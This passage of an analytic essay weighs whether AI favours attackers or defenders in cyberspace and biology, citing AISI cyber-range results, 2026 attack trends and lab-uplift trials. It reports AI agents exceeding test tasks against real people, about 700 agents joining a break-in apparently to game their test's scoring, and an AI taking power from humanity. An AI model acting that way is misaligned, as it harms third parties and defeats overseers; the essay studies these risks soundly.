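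A formal model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) supports him. In the model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because maintaining peace then takes few resources. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely, but wars tend to be smaller, shorter and less damaging. The states do worst between these two extremes. The balance could therefore shift a lot while war deaths stay flat.

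O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, because some theorists expect fewer and larger states when attack is easy. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. This is weak evidence for a shift towards attack, since better transport and administration also make large states possible. But it shows that the choice of measure can reverse the answer.

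Some technologies did shift the balance. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, mentions castles, the cannons that made them obsolete, and the machine guns and barbed wire of the First World War. He thinks Tabarrok has shown only that such shifts aren't the main influence on how often people fight or how many die. Experts may miss even a large shift while it is under way. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, note that most analysts before 1914 failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire already favoured defence. They think growth in the number of existing weapons is easier to predict than the effects of new kinds, which is a reason to take their models seriously for flaw-finding tools but less so for new kinds of weapon that AI invents.

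O'Keefe also reads the graph of war deaths differently. Before 1600, no conflict on it killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several did in each century afterwards. If the worst cases matter most, this rising maximum is more important than the flat average. A reader replied that wars may involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population, but that was a tiny share of the world's. O'Keefe called this a good point. It weakens the inference that weapons became more destructive, though the larger wars were still just as deadly for the world as a whole.

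The record on biological and nuclear weapons is too short to support many conclusions. The writer Gwern, in another comment on Tabarrok's essay, points out that states could build far larger nuclear bombs, or bombs designed to poison whole regions, but that no sane government has a use for them. These weapons are absent from the data because the few states able to build them didn't want to, so their absence is little evidence of how hard they would be to stop.

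### Attackers with nothing to defend

Tabarrok's explanation fits states and organised criminals better than it fits the attackers people worry about most. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected that someone who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon isn't also a defender. O'Keefe extends this to AI. An AI that no longer needed human workers could poison the air with little danger to itself, whereas a human attacker would have to breathe it. It could also invent weapons that people can't operate or copy, so it would have no reason to develop a defence against them.

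This objection assumes an AI that is both hostile and independent of people, which is a much stronger assumption than that a criminal has a good hacking tool. Tabarrok's point still partly holds for criminals, because a ransomware gang has servers, money and identities to protect, and police with better AI threaten all of them.

Defenders also adapt, which is another reason to expect stability. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy counter-drones or keep its carriers farther away.

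This is a good argument against predicting a steady rise in successful attacks, but the balance could change a lot without one. If the navy spends $1 billion to stop the $10,000 of drones, no carrier sinks and the record looks as peaceful as before, but the cost multiple is 100,000. There is some sign of this in Tabarrok's own evidence. He reports that American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which he attributes to economic growth and the spread of the internet. That is almost a fivefold increase over 40 years, and it presumably helped produce the stability.

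Adaptation also requires that an affordable defence exists and that the defender survives long enough to use it. Chris Said, another commenter, notes that if many people could make new viruses, a population might need hundreds of vaccines or long periods of isolation. Both would keep deaths down, but few people would consider life under those conditions normal.

### What a stable average leaves open

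The long-run average risk can be low even if it includes a short, very dangerous period. If the chance of a global catastrophe were 0.01 percent in an ordinary year and 2 percent in each of five years when attackers are ahead, the average over 600 years, about the length of Tabarrok's graph, would be less than 0.03 percent a year. The chance of a catastrophe during those five years would still be almost 10 percent.

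O'Keefe makes this point using the example of conquest. Stronger neighbours have destroyed many societies, and when the conquerors later lost their advantage, it was too late to help those societies. An AI would need to be ahead only once, for long enough, to take power permanently from humanity. Knowing that an advantage won't last also gives its owner a reason to use it quickly. Another commenter on Tabarrok's essay, johnburidan, accepts that attack and defence eventually reach an equilibrium, but asks how long this takes, which equilibrium it is, and what harm people do in the meantime. He says better logistics gave the Mongols an advantage for about 60 years.

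*Vulnerabilities and exploits* forecasts a rough transition for software in 2026 and 2027, after which defenders will have the advantage in finding flaws. It doesn't forecast the same for AI that breaks into live networks, which it suggests may remain a serious problem for much longer. The dates are one analyst's judgement, and the risk will peak at different times for different systems. A browser with a full-time security team and automatic updates could be near the end of the transition while the risk to unmaintained software in an old hospital scanner is still rising.

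People can also change how long the transition lasts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the balance depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for deployment. It gives the example of operators of critical systems, who hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, while attackers don't have to wait. In the software model, the attacker's effort can then grow while the defender's stays the same. If both start at an effort of 1 on a program with ten flaws and only the attacker improves to 5, the expected number of zero-days is 4.5, compared with 2.5 if the defender had kept up.

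## Cyberattacks: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Experiments, patch counts and reports of real attacks from 2025 and 2026 provide a first test of these models. Lohn surveys the arguments for each side and considers how AI would affect each one, so the survey is a convenient list of what to look for. Lohn doesn't try to settle which side was ahead before AI.

### Lohn's eighteen asymmetries

| Who benefits | Asymmetry | Likely effect of AI |
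|---|---|---|
| Defenders | They design and configure the network | Stronger, above all for small organisations |
| Defenders | They can limit the damage in advance | Mixed: AI spots risks but replaces manual controls |
| Defenders | They can watch their own network | Stronger, unless attackers can fool the AI |
| Defenders | They can use all the computing power they can afford | Stronger inside the network |
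| Defenders | An attack must pass every layer | Mixed: more layers, but more attempts |
| Defenders | They outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Probably stronger |
| Defenders | Attacks take time | Weaker |
| Defenders | Attackers risk retaliation | Unclear |
| Defenders | Most attacks are illegal | Little change |
| Attackers | One success is enough | Stronger if AI multiplies attempts |
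| Attackers | They choose whom to attack | Mixed: fewer easy targets, but more software to attack |
| Attackers | They choose when to attack | Perhaps weaker, because defenders have more speed to gain |
| Attackers | They choose their goal | Stronger |
| Attackers | Targets are easy to find | Weaker if AI makes attackers easier to find too |
| Attackers | Defenders' systems must keep running | Weaker if AI can test updates well |
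| Attackers | Defenders have more bureaucracy | Stronger where approval is the slow step |
| Attackers | Many programs repeat the same weakness | Could go either way |
| Attackers | Many systems depend on the same component | Could go either way |

Defenders have an advantage in computing power only during the part of an attack that takes place inside their network. An intruder there can run AI on the company's machines, where a large model would attract attention, or exchange data with a model elsewhere, which the company may also notice. The company can run the largest model it can afford and give it access to all the network's data. But attackers face no such limits when they search a popular program for flaws on their own computers.

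Small organisations may gain the most from AI that configures their defences. One American standard for securing information systems runs to almost 500 pages. Much of the work is more laborious than difficult, but small organisations rarely have the staff for it. Lohn expects that if expert-level AI became widely available, every organisation could protect itself about as well as the best-defended large companies do. Small organisations might even become harder targets than large ones, because their attack surface is smaller.

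On the other hand, AI could remove much of the warning that defenders now get. Some cyberattacks take months to prepare, which is too slow for a government that wants to support an invasion next week. If AI cut the preparation to days, such attacks would become practical, even if AI sped up defence even more. However, a single stage that stays slow can delay the whole attack.

Lohn also explains how a weaker AI could beat a stronger one. Suppose a defender's AI finds and blocks a million methods of attack, while an attacker's AI finds only a thousand. The attacker still gets through if the defender has missed even one of those thousand. If the defender has blocked 99.9 percent of all existing methods, and the attacker finds its thousand at random, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting through. If the defender's AI finds everything the attacker's does, the chance is zero.

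Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace.

### AI agents on both sides of a contest

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared attack with defence by giving both jobs to the same AI. It ran 23 contests on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking legally. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to protect its own machine and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent knew only its target's network address.

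| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Fixed at least one flaw in its own machine | 54.3% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Fixed a flaw, kept every service running and kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

Agents were significantly better at fixing a flaw than at breaking in. But this advantage disappeared when a defence counted as successful only if it also kept every service running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points for interrupting services. Chismon fears this kind of damage from automated defence.

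Balassone and colleagues take the results as evidence of near-parity, and against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers. But with only 46 teams, the results are also compatible with a sizeable advantage for either side. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the success rates for breaking in and for fixing a flaw without interrupting service runs from about 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'.

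It is also unclear how much the fixes protected the machines. By my count from the published match results, opponents broke into eight of the 25 machines whose defenders had fixed a flaw, and five of the 21 whose defenders had fixed none. The fixes may still have helped, because some intruders may have entered before the fix or through another flaw, and some machines may have had flaws that were easier for both sides to find.

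The defenders' success rate depends even more on the definition of success than the paper suggests. It is 15 percent under the paper's strictest definition, but 72 percent if a defender only has to keep the intruder out, because opponents never got into 33 of the 46 machines. Many of the defenders of those 33 machines may have done nothing useful. Hack The Box doesn't publish a list of each machine's flaws, so nobody can tell how often an attack failed because of the defence and how often the attacker didn't find a way in.

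The time limit probably held the attackers back, since only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. People also sometimes redirected agents that had got stuck, so the contests weren't a pure test of AI acting alone.

A tie between two copies of the same AI, starting at the same moment, is little evidence of how a badly defended organisation would fare. A small clinic may have no defending agent at all, and an attacker can spend weeks on it. The contest is better evidence of what would happen if defenders everywhere had AI as good as the attackers' and let it act freely. Even for that, it is limited, because it tested a 2025 model that today's models greatly surpass.

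### Attacks on test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete without help. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

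The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar, independent estimate by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. Lyptus tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts about three hours.

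These results depend heavily on how much computing the attacker uses. Lyptus gave each model a budget of two million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When one model got ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the three-hour figure rose to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the findings. AISI saw the same tendency when it compared seven models on two simulated networks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same further progress, with no sign of levelling off. A test with a small budget may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker can do.

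All of these are measures of attack alone. Attackers' abilities could double every five months without changing the balance if defenders' abilities kept pace.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every run they completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

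The network was designed to be hard to break into. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC helped to review its design. The models were given only a goal, and they reached it by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier test networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

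That difference in speed could decide whether a defender has time to respond. Suppose a security team needs a day to notice an intruder and eight hours to shut it out. The team would stop a typical GPT-6 Astra attack with about ten hours to spare, but a typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack would be over before the team noticed it.

But Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, only automated protection on its machines. The test therefore left out one of the main advantages Lohn lists for defenders, the ability to watch their own network and react. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake made the attack easier too. It removed a layer of defence, in the terms of Lohn's layered model, by letting the AI models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

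A real network might be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy, which had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Real companies have staff who may notice an attack, but also forgotten servers and employees who fall for tricks. The test had no one to respond to an attack, which is realistic for an organisation without a security team. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

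We can't calculate a cost multiple by comparing $168 with the cost of securing a company, because the two newer models succeeded every time, so nobody knows how much defence would have been enough. To find out, AISI would have to strengthen the defences step by step, for example by adding an AI that responds to alarms, until the success rate fell. The $168 also excludes the cost of developing the model. Someone without access to a version with its safeguards removed would have to get around them.

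### Flaws found and fixed

Software makers can use the same abilities to find their own flaws. In spring 2026, The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". He expected AI to uncover many hidden flaws in quick succession, and a rush of updates to follow.

Software makers are now fixing flaws in large numbers. Mozilla fixed 271 in one release of Firefox. Large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update, according to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. He added that the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, fixed more than a thousand in October. Martin (2026) reported these figures on 3 November in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

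A count of fixes shows how many flaws defenders have removed, but not how many are left. Fixing 1,000 flaws removes half of them if the program had 2,000, but only 1% if it had 100,000, which would make little difference to attackers. Such counts also tend to mix serious flaws with minor ones.

Duplicate reports give a better idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose two researchers search a program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, each has probably found about half of the flaws, so the total is about 200. If only one is the same, the total is more like 10,000. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. By this reasoning, the duplicates that annoy the Linux maintainers suggest that the flaws AI can find are running out. But researchers who use similar AI models will find more of the same flaws however many remain, which makes the estimated total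 too low.

There is less evidence that users now install fixes faster. Lohn and Jackson estimated that it took about 100 days for half of all affected systems to be fixed. Combining fixes helps, because testing and installing one update with 300 fixes takes a company much less work than 300 separate updates. But a large update changes more code at once and is more likely to break something, which gives cautious organisations a reason to wait.

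### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. The group divided the attack into smaller tasks for Anthropic's model, Claude, and automated 80 to 90 percent of the operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes how AI agents mapped targets, exploited flaws, moved through networks and analysed intelligence. Anthropic said the group went after about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them.

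If those percentages also describe the labour saved, the staff needed for one campaign could run five at 80 percent, or ten at 90 percent. The real saving may have been smaller, because people usually keep the hardest decisions for themselves. The case shows that a capable group could automate most of an espionage campaign in 2025, but not that automation made its attacks more likely to succeed. It also doesn't show how common such campaigns are, since Anthropic could only detect the ones that used its own model.

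Roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which didn't need a human attacker. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how their cybersecurity test was scored. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

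*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) acknowledges another case, in which agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. It describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By October it had resumed most of its testing.

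These incidents matter for the offence-defence balance because they show that AI agents can increase the number of attackers even if no more people want to attack. But they happened during tests of offensive skills, so they are weak evidence of how often agents would do the same during ordinary work.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In September 2026, when Chismon made his case, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and attacks hadn't risen to match. At the start of November, officials still said they had seen a surge in the number of flaws discovered but no corresponding rise in exploitation. Horne nevertheless warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

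Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Chismon et al., 2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were using software designed for red teams, the people who test an organisation's defences by attacking them. This software directs AI agents that search faster and more thoroughly than human attackers and learn immediately from their failures. The attackers ran it on cheap open-weight models, which AISI estimated in July were four to seven months behind the best closed models, or bought access to models from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

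Japan saw an even clearer increase. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches. However, one break-in at a shared supplier can lead to reports from all its customers, so reports can grow faster than attacks.

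Neither increase proves that the offence-defence balance has become worse. Suppose 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year and 2 percent succeed, which gives 20 breaches. If 300 more gangs start making attempts at the same rate, there are 80 breaches, but the balance has not changed, because each breach costs the attackers as much as before. If AI instead cuts the cost of an attempt to a quarter, the original 100 gangs can each afford 40 attempts, and there are again 80 breaches. The balance has then shifted towards the attackers, because each breach costs them a quarter of what it did, but the regulator would see the same number of breaches as in the first case.

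The two explanations overlap. New gangs may have joined because AI does work they couldn't do themselves, so they can now afford attacks that were once too expensive for them. To separate the effects, researchers would need to know either what attackers spend or how often attempts succeed against organisations whose defences haven't changed, and breach reports contain neither figure.

The NCSC's findings so far point more to cheaper and more frequent attacks than to a new ability to defeat good defences. It found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacking agents are also noisy, so defenders who monitor their systems can detect them easily, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

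This also explains how officials could report a marked rise in attacks but no matching rise in exploitation of the many newly discovered flaws. Attackers didn't need the new flaws, because AI was finding enough old weaknesses. The NCSC gives the examples of a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which AI can now find in minutes.

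Patching shared software such as Linux does not protect an organisation from a key it has forgotten. Keys and settings differ between organisations, unlike the flaws in a shared program, so each organisation has to search for its own forgotten keys and unsafe settings. It can use the same kind of AI tools as attackers, which red teams had before attackers did, and it can give the tools inside information that attackers lack. But an organisation that doesn't search gains nothing from the searches of others.

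## Biological attacks: the hardest case for defenders

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but vaccinating people is slower because a factory has to make every dose, and someone has to deliver it and persuade a person to take it. Nor can anyone restore a human body from a backup, as they can a computer. People also share much the same biology, so a new pathogen can threaten almost everyone at once.

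The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours offence, and adds that AI may tilt the balance further. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Aveggio and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. As Stephen Turner (2025) summarises it in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, four of its five asymmetries favour the attacker:

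- Pathogens multiply by themselves, while vaccines need discovery, tests, approval, manufacture and distribution.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions.
- An attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a new variant, and the defender has to prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail and try again, but a single failure of defence could be a catastrophe.

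The fifth favours defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and no need to hide. Turner calls this a bare advantage that cheaper biology and AI could erode, though he notes that the study isn't mainly about AI.

Some of these points are weaker than they look, although the speed of spread is much harder to dispute. Most of the 1,500 pathogens spread too poorly between people to cause a pandemic, so defenders can focus on a much shorter list. Each failed attempt also puts the attacker at risk, because a secret laboratory can be noticed and its pathogens can infect the person running it.

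Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks biological attacks are hard to defend against mainly because of speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that a pathogen spreads on its own, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they can do this extremely fast, he expects most of the harm to happen first. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence might keep up if people invest in it.

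### The race between spread and vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines arrived faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease, and still came too late for millions of people.

| Date | Event | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | −11 |
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
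| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December 2021 | About 56 percent of the world's people have had at least one dose | 697 |

Countries had confirmed about 1.5 million Covid-19 deaths by the day Britain authorised a vaccine. A year after vaccination began, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after scientists published the genome. If AI had produced the design instantly, it would have saved two of the 326 days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest, and AI can speed those up only partly, because researchers have to wait to see which trial participants fall ill.

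The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. It relies on work done in advance, such as developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses. If the target had been met for COVID-19, a vaccine would have been ready in April 2020. But the 100 days don't include the time before anyone notices the outbreak, or the time needed to vaccinate billions of people.

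Whether 100 days is fast enough depends on how quickly the outbreak grows. Suppose 100 people have caught a disease when the clock starts, and the total then doubles at a steady rate:

| Doubling time | Infected after 100 days | Infected after 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 105 million | Nearly everyone who can catch it |
| 10 days | 102,000 | Nearly everyone who can catch it |
| 20 days | 3,200 | 8 million |
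| 40 days | 570 | 28,000 |

Real outbreaks don't grow this steadily, because people change their behaviour and the disease runs out of people to infect. But the table shows why slowing the spread can matter more than developing a vaccine faster. With a doubling time of five days, a vaccine developed in 100 days arrives after 105 million infections. If masks and distancing stretch the doubling time to 20 days, a vaccine that takes as long to develop as the Covid-19 vaccine did arrives after 8 million infections.

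Delay in noticing the outbreak is just as harmful. If cases double every five days, defenders will face 64 times as many infections when a release goes unnoticed for an extra 30 days. A deliberate release may also look like a natural outbreak at first. Doctors would treat the patients the same way either way, but investigators might start looking for the attacker too late to prevent another release.

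### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

All this assumes that someone can make the pathogen. That takes equipment, materials and practical skill, and a chatbot can supply at most some of the skill. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on whether AI helps in practice as mixed. They report that one model did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, but a written test doesn't measure whether a beginner could carry out the solution.

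*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to test this in a real laboratory, run by the research organisation Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other had only the internet. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on harmless tasks that stand in for the laboratory work of making a virus.

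Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent and 12 percent. AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without AI. They also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

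With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting this. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Amodei wrote that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's results are compatible with a doubling but probably not with a tripling, at least for laboratory work by beginners.

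AI helped beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The exception was a test of long-form virology questions, on which beginners with and without AI scored about the same.

The gap between these two results suggests that the remaining barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the Active Site records, complicates this explanation. It examined the one task on which the AI group had finished behind, which began with a planning step that needed only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have passed that step and only 12 went on to succeed, so the hands-on work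 looked like the obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work. Many of the others had received wrong advice from the AI.

The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, compared with 21 percent by the original count. If all 60 people who started this task had followed a correct plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose a good plan may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several important mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger effect.

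Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that misuse may need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Active Site's results are some evidence against this, because most beginners failed even with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to practise. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory, which the trial did for its participants, and then combine steps that the trial tested separately. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use a better model.

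Trials like this also tend to lag behind the technology. METR (2026) reports that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, better models had already replaced the ones tested.

Trained scientists may be a greater concern than beginners. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes experts more efficient. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of worrying biology research with its model Claude, and Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) notes that the users were scientists. The cases don't show that any of them wanted to make a weapon. But a trained scientist already has the practical skill that Active Site's participants lacked, and would gain more from good advice.

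### Ability and motive

Few people have ever attempted a biological attack, although the tools of biology have become far cheaper. Amodei thinks this is because the ability and the wish to kill large numbers of people rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to make a dangerous pathogen has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose. He fears that AI will remove the need for years of disciplined training, so that a disturbed person could do what only a trained virologist can do now.

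If he is right, AI's largest effect would be on the number of capable attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people make an attempt in a decade and each has a one in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 2 percent. If AI triples each person's chance, the overall chance rises to 6 percent. If AI also persuades 200 more people that an attempt is worth making, each with the same tripled chance, the overall chance rises to 48 percent. A trial can measure how much AI helps each person, but not how many people would try.

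Forecasters expect AI to increase the risk of a human-caused outbreak by less than it increases wet-lab skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that such an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Presumably they think most people would still lack the necessary materials, patience or motive.

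Amodei concedes part of this. He says the best objection to his view, though one he rarely hears, is that bad actors may not use the ability AI gives them. The work takes months, most disturbed people lack that much patience, and a disease is hard to aim. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as the ability becomes widespread. But he points out that ideological terrorists do plan for years, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did, and that even a very rare motive only has to appear once. This is the "only once" argument from the Brighton bombing, applied to a case where one success really could be intolerable.

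### Attackers who might infect themselves

A contagious disease can infect the person who released it, as well as their family, their compatriots and people who share their cause. A state could try to vaccinate its own people first, but a campaign of that size would be hard to hide and would warn everyone else.

This restraint is strongest where the potential harm is greatest. An agent that doesn't pass between people is safer for the attacker, but it harms only the people it reaches directly. The anthrax letters of 2001, for example, killed five people. An attacker who wants millions of deaths needs the disease to spread, and then can't control where it goes.

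None of the attacks that Amodei lists used a contagious agent. He attributes this to a lack of ability. If he is right, AI could remove that obstacle. If the attackers also feared contagion or had no use for it, better AI would change less. Too few people have attempted biological attacks for us to know which explanation is correct.

Fear of infection wouldn't deter an attacker who expects to die or who wants everyone to die. It wouldn't deter an AI either, although an AI that still depended on people to run power stations and make chips would have a practical reason to keep them alive.

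Fear of infection does much to deter states and most organised groups, but very little to deter the few attackers who would aim for a catastrophe. This deterrent may also weaken with time. Amodei worries that advances in biology could make attacks more selective, which would give attackers less to fear.

### Defences that work against any pathogen

Defenders can slow a pathogen's spread before they identify it. A good mask filters particles whatever they carry, and ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light reduce the risk of catching many airborne diseases indoors. These measures remove much of the attacker's advantage in choosing among 1,500 pathogens.

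The effects of these measures multiply. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others on average, and masks halve that number and cleaner air halves it again, each infects 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. In an outbreak that starts with 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would bring about six new cases with both measures, compared with 5.9 million with neither. Neither measure has to work perfectly, as long as together they bring the average below one.

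Masks help only after someone has raised the alarm, since few people will wear one every day in case of an attack. Cleaner air is one of the few defences that also works in the weeks before anyone notices a release. But many buildings would need new equipment, and Amodei lists ultraviolet disinfection among the technologies that still need research. Neither measure does much against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

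Early-warning systems shorten the time an outbreak spreads undetected. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage, or in samples from travellers, and look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. The steep fall in the price of sequencing helps defenders. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak ten days earlier means a quarter as many infections when the response begins.

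DNA screening is meant to prevent an attack altogether. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that contained the sequence of a historical pandemic virus. When he wrote, in January 2026, no US federal rule required suppliers to screen. If screening is voluntary, an attacker whom 37 suppliers refuse can still order from the 38th. Screening therefore provides most of its protection only once nearly every supplier takes part, much as the last unfixed flaws matter most in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model.

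AI companies can also block dangerous answers. According to Amodei, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons add close to 5 percent to the cost of running some of its models. Specialised biology software has much less protection. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards.

Some of these defences are cheap for a government. Reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, assuming a price of $30 each. A full programme would cost much more. In 2022 the World Bank and the WHO estimated that the world needs to spend $31.1 billion a year on preparing for pandemics, mostly on surveillance, laboratories and health systems. They also estimated that poorer countries would need $10.5 billion a year more in outside help than they were getting. Cleaning the air in most public buildings would be an additional cost.

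The $31.1 billion annual defence programme costs about 62,000 times as much as a $500,000 attack, but it also protects against every other attack and against natural pandemics. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. If a pandemic that bad has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $276 billion a year, and the programme pays for itself if it prevents a little over a tenth of that. Preparation is therefore probably worth the money even if nobody ever attempts an attack.

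### Which asymmetry matters most

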